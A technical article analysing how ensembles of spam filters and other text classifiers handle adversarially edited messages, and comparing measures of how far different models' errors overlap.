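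The ensembles contain the best three models (fastText, LSTM and BERT), the best five or all seven. The published results for the three-model ensemble can be checked for consistency. A message flagged by two members counts once under the any-flag rule and once under the majority rule, so the catch rates under the three rules must add up to the sum of the members' own catch rates. On look-alike characters, the rules give 83.4% + 45.4% + 18.4% = 147.2%, and the members give 33.4% + 72.4% + 41.3% = 147.1%. The totals match this closely for all nine edits.

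### How often three different models missed the same message

In the table below, the second-to-last column shows the product of the three miss rates. The last column shows the share of messages that got past all three models, and therefore past the any-flag rule.

| Edit | fastText misses | LSTM misses | BERT misses | All three, if independent | All three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray space | 23.7% | 50.3% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
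| Inserted letter | 29.3% | 24.5% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Deleted letter | 27.3% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Swapped letters | 26.5% | 23.2% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Similar symbol, such as "0" for "o" | 29.1% | 24.5% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Replaced word | 29.3% | 27.3% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Invisible character | 66.6% | 27.8% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Look-alike character | 66.6% | 27.6% | 58.7% | 10.8% | 16.6% |
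| Reversed display order | 66.6% | 27.8% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Joint misses exceed the independence baseline for every edit. They are about one and a half times the baseline with look-alike characters and nearly five times with stray spaces. The ratio tends to be larger where the baseline is tiny, so message counts are easier to compare. BERT missed 23 of the messages with stray spaces. If the three models erred independently, about three of those would also have got past both of the others, but 13 did.

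The three models miss some of the same messages even before any editing. If their misses were independent, all three would miss 0.0016% of the roughly 5,000 spam messages in the full test set, or less than one message. The any-flag rule missed 0.40%, about 20 messages. The models failed together this often even though they differ in both architecture and the way they split text, which is what Salman and colleagues were looking for in an ensemble.

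The ensemble still helps, and its gain over BERT is large where BERT is weak and another member isn't. On look-alike characters, the any-flag rule caught 83.4% of messages, compared with 41.3% for BERT alone and 72.4% for the LSTM, the best single member. On stray spaces, BERT alone caught 94.1%, and the any-flag rule raised that to 96.7%.

The number of edited messages is uncertain. Salman and colleagues describe a random sample of 300 from the test set, but they also report catch rates such as 96.94%, which fits 380 out of 392 and can't come from 300 messages. The set also doesn't look like a random sample. Before any editing, LightGBM caught 62.8% of it, compared with 85.3% of the spam in the full test set. That gap is far too large to be chance, though BERT did equally well on both. The messages may therefore have been unusually hard for word-count models even before they were edited.

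### What happens as the ensemble grows

The next table gives the share of spam caught by each ensemble under each rule.

| Members and rule | Unedited | Stray space | Invisible character | Look-alike character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, any-flag | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| Three, majority | 99.2% | 80.1% | 76.8% | 45.4% |
| Three, consensus | 90.8% | 43.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| Five, any-flag | 99.7% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 85.0% |
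| Five, majority | 95.9% | 53.1% | 44.4% | 31.6% |
| Five, consensus | 69.6% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Seven, any-flag | 99.7% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Seven, majority | 89.0% | 32.9% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Seven, consensus | 51.0% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

Going from five models to seven changes none of the any-flag results, including those for the six edits left out of the table. Salman and colleagues don't list the members of each ensemble, but the two added models can be inferred from the consensus results. A consensus can't catch more spam than its weakest member, and the five-model consensus caught 69.6% of unedited spam, more than the random forest (61.7%) or LightGBM (62.8%) caught alone. These two tree models must therefore be the ones added last, and neither caught any edited message that the other five all missed.

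This is a poor result for word-count trees as partners, though they joined an ensemble that already had another word-count model. Pairing LightGBM with BERT alone could not have helped BERT much more on look-alike characters. BERT caught 41.3% of those messages and LightGBM caught 6.6%, so the pair could have caught at most 47.9%. On stray spaces, LightGBM caught 9.9%, which is enough in principle to cover all of BERT's misses, but the published totals don't show whether it did.

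Under majority voting the two tree models did real harm. They reduced the catch rate on look-alike characters from 31.6% to 17.6%. Three flags are enough with five members, but seven members require four, and the newcomers hardly ever supplied one. This is the bad side of Condorcet's theorem, since most members were now wrong most of the time. (Salman and colleagues give 20.15% for look-alike characters in their text, which appears to be the figure for invisible characters.)

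A majority vote of three classifiers caught 80.1% of messages with stray spaces, while BERT alone caught 94.1%. On messages with look-alike characters, the vote caught 45.4% and the LSTM alone caught 72.4%. Majority voting protects an ensemble when a minority of its members fail, but here fastText and the LSTM often failed together and outvoted BERT.

### The price in false alarms

On unedited messages, the any-flag rule gave these results:

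| Any-flag ensemble | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three models | 0.40% | 2.86% |
| Five models | 0.23% | 11.26% |
| Seven models | 0.21% | 11.36% |

BERT alone missed 1.06% of spam and flagged 0.30% of legitimate messages. If 5% of 10,000 messages were spam, all of it unedited, the three-model ensemble would catch about three more spam messages than BERT but wrongly flag about 243 more legitimate ones. If a tenth of the spam contained look-alike characters, the ensemble would catch about 24 more spam messages than BERT, with the same number of extra false flags. The ensemble is worth using only if edited spam is common or missing it does serious harm.

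Lowering BERT's threshold would also catch more spam and raise more false alarms. Salman and colleagues don't compare the ensemble with a BERT model set to the same false-alarm rate, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from flagging messages more readily. That can hardly explain the rise from 41.3% to 83.4% on look-alike characters, but it could well explain the gain of two or three points on stray spaces.

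The false-alarm rates reported for the larger ensembles can't be right if the members' own rates are. Böttcher and colleagues show that when an ensemble flags a text if any member does, its false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of its members' rates, however correlated their errors are. The five members' rates add up to 5.64%, about half of the reported 11.26%, and all seven add up to 6.38%. The three-model ensemble's rate of 2.86% is slightly too low, since it should be at least the LSTM's own 2.90%. Perhaps the ensembles used different versions of the models, but the claim that five models produce four times as many false alarms as three needs checking.

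Salman and colleagues recommend the majority or consensus rule for banking messages and one-time passwords, or else the any-flag rule with only three models. They give no false-alarm rates for majority and consensus voting, but the members' own rates limit how high the majority's can be. A majority of the best three needs two votes, so any false alarm must include BERT or fastText, whose rates are 0.30% and 0.34%. The majority's rate therefore can't exceed their sum, 0.64%. The recommendation makes sense for unedited messages, but the majority rule lets through more than half of the spam edited with look-alike characters.

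Other rules fall in between. There are 256 ways to turn the results of three tests into a verdict. Böttcher and colleagues searched all of them for three Covid tests, assuming the tests erred independently. One of the best rules was to call a patient infected if the most specific test was positive or if both of the others were. It caught 84.6% of infections, compared with 68.7% for the most specific test alone, and added almost no false alarms.

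The spam version would flag a message if BERT flags it, or if fastText and the LSTM both do. Like the majority rule, it would wrongly flag at most 0.64% of legitimate messages. It would catch everything BERT catches, so it would catch at least 94.1% of the spam messages with stray spaces, compared with 80.1% for the majority rule. For spam with look-alike characters, it would catch between 45.4% and 56.3%, judging from the published totals. That is well below the any-flag rule's 83.4%, because only one classifier, often the LSTM, flagged many of those messages.

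### Training BERT on edited messages

Salman and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds edited examples to a model's training data. They trained one version of BERT on all nine kinds of edit and another only on inserted letters and invisible characters.

The version trained on two kinds of edit came within 2.3 percentage points of the full version on other visible edits. It did worse on look-alike characters, catching 79.7% of them, compared with 99.5% for the full version and 41.3% without adversarial training. Training on one edit seems to help with edits that damage the text in a similar way, but much less with characters from another alphabet.

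Replacing the ordinary BERT in the three-model ensemble with the version trained on two edits gave an any-flag catch rate of 88.6% on look-alike characters, with 2.94% false alarms. (The study's text also gives 91.42%, but its table gives 88.6%.) On its own, that version of BERT caught 79.7%, while the fully trained BERT caught 99.5% with 0.82% false alarms. Salman and colleagues take the ensemble's result as evidence that a well-designed ensemble beats a single adversarially trained model, but it beat only the first of these two. Where the edit is known in advance, training on it works much better than voting.

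Salman and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the messages used for full adversarial training came from the test set or the training set. If they came from the test set, the 99.5% in that comparison may partly reflect messages the model had already seen. For the version trained on two edits, they say explicitly that the examples came from the training set.

The ensemble's results also don't fit those of its members. If BERT catches 79.7% of the look-alike messages and the LSTM catches 72.4%, then at least 79.7% + 72.4% − 100% = 52.1% of the messages must be caught by both. A majority vote must catch at least as many, but the reported figure is 48.6%. So at least one model in the ensemble must differ from the one whose individual results Salman and colleagues report, which makes it impossible to work out how much the other two members contributed.

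### Public models, phone apps and the spam they missed

Salman and colleagues ran the same tests on spam filters built by others. They downloaded 33 models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, found that 11 worked, and combined the best seven. The any-flag rule caught 45.2% of messages with look-alike characters with three of these models and 81.9% with five, while false alarms rose from 0.82% to 13.80%.

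Most of that increase comes from one of the seven models, ngadou_bert, which wrongly flags 13.02% of legitimate messages by itself. The false-alarm rates of the other six add up to only 2.52%, so ngadou_bert must be among the five. A better choice would have been mrm8488_bert, a tiny BERT that caught 70.9% of the look-alike messages with a false-alarm rate of 0.52%. Adding only this model to the original three would have guaranteed a catch rate of at least 70.9% and kept false alarms at or below 1.34%. Under the any-flag rule, one member with a high false-alarm rate gives the whole ensemble a high rate, so the choice of members matters more than their number.

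Deployed products also did poorly. Three phone apps missed between 8% and 27% of unedited spam and between 57% and 60% of the messages with look-alike characters. Three online services missed between 17% and 85% of unedited spam, and the one that missed the least also flagged 65% of legitimate messages.

Salman and colleagues sorted missed spam messages into 12 categories, using a random sample of 200 for the public models. Promotions made up 54.8% of the misses under majority voting and 53.5% under consensus voting. For the phone apps, the shares were 36.0% and 44.4%. Many of the missed promotions were long, or mixed an offer into otherwise legitimate content, without the usual trigger words. Without knowing what share of all spam is promotional, we can't tell whether promotions are harder to catch or just more common. Salman and colleagues also didn't sort the misses of their own seven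 models, so the roughly 20 unedited messages that got past all three of fastText, the LSTM and BERT remain unexplained.

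## Measuring how far two models' errors overlap

The published results for the seven spam filters give each filter's catch rate but not its verdict on each message, so they can't show whether LightGBM catches any of the messages that BERT misses. Finding out requires running both models on the same messages and counting how many both catch, only LightGBM catches, only BERT catches, and neither catches. Suppose a tree model and a transformer classify the same 1,000 edited spam messages. The tree model misses 200, the transformer misses 100, and 60 messages get past both.

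| | Transformer catches | Transformer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model catches | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Tree model misses | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The usual measures of overlap are all calculated from these four counts, written below as a = 760, b = 40, c = 140 and d = 60, with N = 1,000. The column "If independent" keeps both miss rates but has only 20 messages getting past both models, the number expected if their errors were independent. The last column assumes the most overlap these miss rates allow, where all 100 of the transformer's misses are among the tree model's 200.

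| Measure | Formula | Example | If independent | At most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | d/N | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Ratio to independence baseline | d·N/((c + d)(b + d)) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Jaccard overlap | d/(b + c + d) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement | (b + c)/N | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| φ | (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) | 0.78 | 0 | 1 |
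| Cohen's κ | (observed − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Tree model's misses that the transformer catches | c/(c + d) | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Transformer's misses that the tree model catches | b/(b + d) | 40% | 80% | 0% |

### Counts of shared misses

The joint failure rate is the share of messages that get past an any-flag ensemble of the two models, so it is the most useful single number for anyone running one. But it depends on each model's accuracy as well as on how far their errors overlap. Two models that each miss half of all messages have a joint failure rate of 0.25 even if their errors are independent, about four times the rate in the example.

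Dividing the joint miss rate by the independence baseline removes part of the effect of accuracy. In the example, joint misses are three times as common as they would be if the models' errors were independent. But the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the higher miss rate, so it could reach 5 here but only 2 if the tree model missed half of the messages. For three models, the limit is 1 divided by the product of the two highest miss rates.

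This limit affects how to read the results for Salman and colleagues' three best filters. Although the ratio was higher for stray spaces (4.7 out of a possible 8.4) than for look-alike characters (1.5 out of a possible 2.6), the other two filters missed a similar share of the best member's misses in both cases, 56% and 60% respectively.

Jaccard overlap leaves out the messages that both models catch. In the example, 60 of the 240 messages that got past at least one model got past both, an overlap of 0.25. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) uses Jaccard overlap to compare the sentences that different language models mislabel, and finds errors correlated enough to limit the benefit of simple ensembles. The measure depends heavily on the models' accuracy. Two independent models that miss 50% and 40% of messages have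 an overlap of 0.29, more than the correlated pair in the example. The overlap also can't exceed the lower miss rate divided by the higher one, so a strong model paired with a weak one always scores low.

Disagreement is the share of messages that exactly one model misses. It is easy to misread, because a high value can come from useful differences or simply from one bad model. An identity that Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses makes the problem clear:

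average miss rate = joint failure rate + ½ × disagreement

In the example, the average miss rate of 0.15 is the joint failure rate, 0.06, plus half the disagreement rate, 0.09. If the average miss rate were 0.40 and disagreement were still 0.18, the joint failure rate would be 0.31. Given the average miss rate, then, either disagreement or the joint failure rate can be calculated from the other. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) makes the related point that a majority vote can't improve much on the average member when disagreement is small compared with the average error rate.

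### φ, Yule's Q and Cohen's kappa

These three measures are 0 when errors are independent and positive when ad exceeds bc. φ is the correlation in the formula for two members, so φ and the two miss rates together give the joint miss rate. Its weakness is that its maximum is below 1 when the miss rates differ. In the example, the maximum is 0.67.

Yule's Q has no such ceiling. It reaches 1 when one model misses everything the other misses, and in that case the weaker model adds nothing under the any-flag rule. But a single empty cell is enough to make Q equal 1, even with almost no evidence. This would happen, for example, if the transformer missed only three messages and the tree model happened to miss all three.

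Cohen's κ measures how far the two models' agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The models are both right or both wrong on 82% of the messages. Independent models with the same miss rates would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The excess is 8 points out of a possible 26, so κ is 0.31. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used κ in this way to compare image classifiers with people, and called it "error consistency".

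In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ by supposing that one model copies some of its verdicts from the other and decides the rest independently. If both models are equally accurate, κ is the share it copies. If their accuracy differs, the share also depends on which model does the copying. To produce the overlap in the example, the transformer would have to copy 25% of its verdicts from the tree model, or the tree model would have to copy 44% of its verdicts from the transformer.

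Klein and colleagues warn that a low κ may only reflect a gap in accuracy. If one model makes no errors, κ is 0 however many the other makes. More than one version of κ is also in use, so a published value needs its formula beside it. A version for whole ensembles, based on the members' average accuracy, gives 0.29 for the same four counts.

### What one model catches for the other

The measures so far stay the same if the two models swap places, but the value of adding a second model depends on which one the operator already runs. The transformer alone lets 100 of the messages through, and adding the tree model under the any-flag rule reduces that to 60. If the operator starts with the tree model, adding the transformer reduces the number from 200 to 60.

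The tree model catches 80% of all messages but only 40% of those that the transformer misses, so adding it to the transformer brings half the benefit that its overall catch rate would suggest. The transformer's catch rate drops less, from 90% of all messages to 70% of those that the tree model misses.

These two shares are probably the clearest figures for deciding whether a particular partner is worth adding. They have to be read alongside false-alarm rates, because a model that flags every message catches 100% of any partner's misses.

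### Whether low overlap predicts a better ensemble

Researchers usually call low overlap "diversity", and many hoped to build better ensembles by selecting members for it. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) tested ten measures. Four are averages over pairs of members: Q, φ, disagreement and the joint failure rate, which the paper calls "double fault". The other six use all members at once, such as how much the number of correct members varies from one item to the next.

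In their first experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker simulated ensembles of three, five or nine classifiers, each right 60% or 70% of the time. All ten measures closely tracked how much a majority vote improved on the best member, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 (1 would mean the measure and the improvement ranked the ensembles identically). But in these simulations every member had about the same accuracy and every pair had about the same overlap, which is rarely true of real classifiers.

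In the second experiment, the overlap could differ between pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 items. Most of the correlations fell to about 0.52. In one of these ensembles, the classifiers' errors were negatively correlated on average, yet the majority vote was right on only 17 items, one fewer than each classifier alone.

The link nearly disappeared on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten measurements of breast tumours among three classifiers in every possible way, producing 14,700 ensembles. No measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's gain over the best member, and the correlation for Q was only 0.17. A fourth experiment, with nine classifiers and two other datasets, also gave mostly weak correlations, although the joint failure rate had stronger ones in some settings.

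The breast tumour experiment is the closest of the four to a heterogeneous ensemble, since its members use different inputs. Its gains from voting were small, so, as Kuncheva and Whitaker acknowledge, there was little for any measure to predict. They still favour seeking diverse classifiers, but doubt that any of the measures can guide the choice. For readers who want a measure anyway, they recommend Q, because it is easy to calculate and 0 means independence.

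Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, offer an explanation. For a given average accuracy, the six measures they study depend only on the sum of the squares of the number of members that miss each text. The smaller this sum, the higher the diversity. A majority vote depends on something else, namely whether more than half of the members miss a particular text. Two ensembles of five members, each with eight misses on six texts, show the difference:

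| Ensemble | Members that miss each text | Sum of squares | Texts the majority misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 14 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 16 | 0 |

Ensemble A scores as more diverse on all six measures, but ensemble B has the better majority vote. The misses of B's models fall on fewer texts, but no more than two models miss the same one.

Kim repeated the test with 30 current language models on multiple-choice questions, using every possible group of two, three or four models. In groups of three, the gain from voting tended to be smaller when the models disagreed more (a correlation of −0.67) and larger when their Jaccard overlap was higher (0.54). Taken literally, these correlations would mean that shared errors make voting more effective.

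A more likely explanation is that the measures mostly reflect accuracy. The accuracy of a group's best and average member accounted for 92% of the variation in disagreement and 86% of the variation in the average joint failure rate of pairs. After Kim adjusted for accuracy, groups with more joint failure tended to gain less, as expected, and the correlation between Jaccard overlap and gain also became negative. Even then, the joint failure rate predicted poorly which groups would beat their best member. It ranked a successful group above an unsuccessful one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

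So a low overlap score is a weak reason to choose an ensemble. It makes more sense to use the four counts to find out what a specific pair misses, and to test the intended voting rule directly.

### Why averages over pairs mislead for larger ensembles

Two sets of three classifiers can have the same overlap in every pair and still differ in how often all three fail, as the earlier example with four texts showed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examines how much this matters with up to 67 language models from 21 providers.

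Fifteen models answered 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them (3.3%). The average φ between pairs of models was 0.46. Given that average, a standard statistical model predicts that all 15 would fail on only 0.11% of questions, one-thirtieth of the observed rate.

In this prediction, each language model gets a hidden score for each question, drawn from a bell curve, and answers wrongly if the score falls below a cutoff that matches the model's error rate. Different models' scores are correlated because they share a common component. The predicted joint failure rate is the probability that every model's score falls below its cutoff on the same question.

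Using φ as the correlation between the hidden scores underestimates that correlation, because right and wrong answers record only which side of the cutoff a score falls on. In the worked example, φ is 0.33, but the hidden scores need a correlation of about 0.6 to produce 60 joint misses. Statisticians call this higher figure the tetrachoric correlation.

Chen doesn't give a corrected prediction for the 15-model pool, but does for all 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems:

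| Source of the figure | All 67 models wrong | Observed rate ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5.2% (17 problems) | – |
| Predicted from average φ | 0.16% | 32 |
| Predicted from average tetrachoric correlation | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| Predicted from a separate tetrachoric correlation for every pair | 2.3% | 2.25 |

Most of the apparent gap therefore came from using the wrong correlation, which presumably also inflated the 30-fold figure for the smaller pool. An excess of about 2.5 times remains, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Chen found a similar excess of 3.1 times for 18 models on programming problems, though with only five joint failures. The cause is probably a set of questions that every model gets wrong, which statistics calculated from pairs of models cannot represent.

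The excess grows with the size of the ensemble. There is no excess for two models, because the correlation is calculated from their joint failures. As Chen drew larger random groups from the 67 models, the excess rose steadily to 2.5. An ensemble of three or five text classifiers would probably show a much smaller excess, but there is little reason to estimate the joint failure rate from pairs when one can count the texts that every member misses.

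It is also unclear how well these results carry over to text classifiers. Chen gave the models 79 science questions with and without answer options. Without options, there were ten questions that every model got wrong, and with options there were almost none. A spam filter has only two possible verdicts, but it doesn't get a spam message right by guessing at random, as a language model can when it has four options.

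### The oracle, and how much of the gain a vote achieves

Oracle accuracy is the share of texts that at least one member gets right, or 1 minus the joint failure rate. In the worked example it is 94%. The transformer alone catches 90%, so combining the two verdicts can add at most four percentage points. Chen shows that this limit applies to any rule that outputs one of the members' verdicts. A stacking model isn't bound by it, since it could learn to flag a text that both members score at 0.45, below their flagging threshold of 0.5.

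A spam filter can match the oracle's catch rate by using the any-flag rule. To match the oracle on legitimate messages too, it would have to apply the consensus rule to those messages, which it can't identify in advance. Oracle accuracy on a mixture of spam and legitimate messages is therefore usually out of reach, so a high oracle accuracy is little reason to expect a real filter to do well.

Majority votes often fall far below the oracle. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 language models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the best single model reached 90.5% and a majority vote of all 15 only 84.3%. In Kim's experiments, every group had at least one question that its best member got wrong and another member got right, but a majority vote of three beat the best member in only 10% of groups. The share rises to 19% if the best member is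 chosen on one half of the questions and compared with the vote on the other half. This is fairer to the vote because nobody knows for certain in advance which member is best.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measure how much of the expected benefit a majority vote delivers. They call it redundancy effectiveness:

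(accuracy of the vote − average accuracy of the members) / (accuracy of the vote if errors were independent − average accuracy of the members)

An effectiveness of 1 means the vote gains as much as it would if the errors were independent, and 0 means it gains nothing. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and ran the programs on the same tests. Votes of three programs had an effectiveness of 0.43, and votes of five had 0.44. When all the programs came from the same language model, the figures dropped to 0.27 and 0.24. The absolute benefit was small, with single programs fully correct 88% of the time and votes of five 91%.

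The same calculation works for the three best spam filters of Salman and colleagues. On messages with stray spaces, the average member caught 73.4%, a majority vote caught 80.1%, and a majority vote of independent filters would have caught 85.1%. That gives an effectiveness of 0.57, although BERT alone caught 94.1%. The measure compares the vote with the average member, so a vote can score well and still be worse than its best member.

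This measure also fails when members are wrong about half of the time. On look-alike characters, the average member caught 49.0%, and a majority vote would have caught only 47.9% if the members' errors were independent. Both the expected and actual gains are negative, so their ratio is meaningless.

### How to run the measurement

How far two models' errors overlap depends on their thresholds, so the thresholds need to be set before the overlap is measured. The simplest approach is to set them on a separate collection of legitimate messages so that every model flags the same share, say 1%. Salman and colleagues compared an LSTM that flagged 2.90% of legitimate messages with a BERT model that flagged 0.30%. The LSTM's greater tendency to flag messages may explain some of the look-alike spam that only it caught. Any single model compared with the ensemble also needs a threshold that gives it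 the ensemble's false-alarm rate.

Clean and edited texts need separate tables. Suppose two models each miss 5% of clean spam and 60% of edited spam, and their errors are independent within each group. In a test set with equal numbers of both, φ is 0.34, only because both models miss edited spam more often. For the same reason, each family of edits needs its own table. A joint failure rate of 6% could be an average of 1% for misspellings and 11% for paraphrases, and an attacker can send only paraphrases. False alarms also need a separate table, based on legitimate messages.

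Checking the true labels also matters, especially for texts that every member gets wrong, because an edit that changed a text's meaning would otherwise count as a joint failure. Chen guarded against a similar problem by keeping only programming problems whose known correct solution passed the automatic tests. Agreement between models cannot replace true labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models acting as judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them.

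Joint failures are often rare, so their number is uncertain. An exact binomial interval, also known as a Clopper-Pearson interval, is suitable for the joint failure rate:

| Joint misses | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 1,000 | 6% | 4.6% to 7.7% |
| 6 of 100 | 6% | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| 0 of 130 | 0% | 0% to 2.8% |

Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for κ. It draws 1,000 messages at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each message's two verdicts together, then recalculates κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which would run from roughly 0.23 to 0.38 in the worked example. The same procedure works for the other measures. If the test set contains several edited versions of each original message, the bootstrap should draw originals, each with all its versions, because versions of the same message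 are likely to succeed or fail together.

Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, the confidence interval for κ can be about 0.2 wide, and that many published differences in κ between image models weren't statistically significant. When one model makes very few errors, some bootstrap samples contain none of them. κ is 0 in those samples, so the bootstrap estimates are too low on average.

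A test of statistical significance doesn't measure the size of the overlap, because its result also depends on the number of tests. Nogueira and colleagues report a score Z, the excess of joint failures over the number expected under independence, in units of its standard deviation. With T tests, Z equals φ·√(T − 1), so the worked example scores 10.5 with 1,000 messages and would score 3.3 with 100 messages in the same proportions. They found an average Z of 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and concluded that failures overlap more on edge cases. But each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, which would raise Z even if φ stayed the same. The rise in φ is probably much smaller.

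### Which model the edits were made against

Texts edited against the tree model, against the transformer and against the whole ensemble belong in three separate test sets. Each set is hardest for the system it was edited against, so pooling the first two makes the models look more complementary than they are. The third set measures how well the ensemble resists an attacker who adapts to it.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, show how strongly the choice of target model can affect a test. They used one language model at a time to remove the easy examples from four standard test sets, then evaluated 18 models on what remained. Scores generally fell, especially for models built on the same pretrained network as the filtering model. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model. The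 filtered sets contained an unusually large share of examples whose labels human annotators disagreed about, which is another reason to check labels by hand.

Measuring the overlap requires keeping failed attacks in the test set. Suppose a researcher keeps only the 200 messages that fooled the tree model, and the transformer misses 60 of them, so 30% of the edits transfer. The tree model's miss rate is 100% because of how the messages were selected. The independence baseline is therefore 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, which equals the joint failure rate, so the ratio is 1. κ is 0, and φ and Q are undefined because they require dividing by zero. All four measures would be the same if 90% of the edits transferred, but a careless reader could take the ratio and κ as proof that the two models err independently.

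## Evidence that feature-based and neural models make different errors

Few studies count how often a feature-based model and a neural model get the same texts wrong. Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding*, did this for every pair of four classifiers, using text that nobody had edited to mislead the classifiers. The classifiers label sentences from issue reports, which are online threads where programmers discuss a bug or a proposed feature. The labels include "bug reproduction", "solution discussion" and "social conversation".

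### LightGBM, BERT and RoBERTa on issue reports

The first dataset has 4,330 sentences of 13 types from three AI software libraries. The second has 4,241 sentences of 12 types from OpenJ9, a program that runs Java software.

| Model | Input | Accuracy, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 14 facts about the sentence, such as its author's role, its length and its place in the thread | 64% | 58% |
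| LightGBM | The same 14 facts and TF-IDF word counts | 68% | 65% |
| BERT | The sentence | 54% | 61% |
| RoBERTa | The sentence | 56% | 62% |

On the first dataset, LightGBM correctly classified 56% of the sentences that RoBERTa got wrong, while BERT correctly classified only 26%. On the second dataset, the figures were 48% and 28%. So RoBERTa gained much more from being paired with a tree model than with another transformer.

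LightGBM corrected more of RoBERTa's errors than BERT did partly because it was the most accurate of the four models, and a more accurate model corrects more of any other model's errors. If all errors on the first dataset were independent, LightGBM would correct 68% of RoBERTa's errors and BERT 54%, a gap of 14 percentage points. The actual gap was 30 points. On the second dataset, LightGBM was only 4 points more accurate than BERT but corrected 20 points more of RoBERTa's errors. The random forest is an even clearer example, because it was the least accurate model on the second dataset yet corrected 49% of RoBERTa's errors, compared with BERT's 28%.

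The correction rates and accuracies together are enough to calculate φ, the correlation between two models' errors:

| Pair | φ, first dataset | φ, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random forest and LightGBM | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| LightGBM and RoBERTa | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Random forest and RoBERTa | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Errors are about twice as correlated within a model family as between LightGBM and RoBERTa. But the feature-based models also used information that the transformers lacked about who wrote each sentence, when, and where it appeared in the thread. This information helps a lot. For example, sentences that describe a bug's behaviour mostly come near the start of a thread. The random forest, which uses no words, makes the errors least like RoBERTa's. LightGBM uses the words too, and its errors overlap more with RoBERTa's. This suggests that much of the difference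 comes from the extra information, so a tree model and a transformer that both use only the text might make much more similar errors.

The data split may also have favoured the tree models. Tamanna and colleagues appear to have assigned sentences to training and test sets one at a time. Sentences from the same comment have identical timing values, so a tree model could use those values to match a test sentence to training sentences from the same comment and predict the same type. That would help explain why the random forest reached an F1 score of 0.66 on sentences about potential new issues, while BERT reached 0.23.

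Combining all four models improved accuracy, but by much less than a perfect choice among their predictions would have. At least one of the other three models correctly classified 64% of the sentences LightGBM got wrong on the first dataset and 62% on the second. All four models misclassified about 12% and 13% of all sentences, compared with about 2% if their errors were independent. An oracle that chose a correct prediction whenever one was available would therefore reach about 88% and 87% accuracy. The best stacking models, which received the four predicted types along with other features, reached 73% and 69%, 4 or 5 points better than LightGBM alone.

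### Generated text and edited text

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compares two detectors of AI-written text that take only the text as input. One is a logistic regression on 14 style features, such as vocabulary variety, sentence length and punctuation. The other is EditLens, a neural detector that scores how much AI contributed to a text. The texts were human-written, fully AI-generated, or human-written and then edited by an AI system, for instance to make the text "flow more naturally". None of the editing was meant to evade detection.

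The table below reports AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table also gives detection rates at a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Edited or generated? AUROC | Detection rate | Human or edited? AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | 0.98 | 91.0% | 0.80 | 33.8% |
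| EditLens (Llama version) | 0.85 | 29.6% | 0.97 | 91.2% |
| Average of the two scores | 0.99 | 95.2% | 0.94 | 70.7% |

Each detector is strong where the other is weak. Generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and spreads its words more evenly, while edited text stays close to its human source on both measures. Style features therefore distinguish edited text easily from generated text but poorly from human text. EditLens, however, takes the words themselves as input. The word "notably" is 27 times as common in the edited texts as in the human ones, and none of the 14 style features counts individual words.

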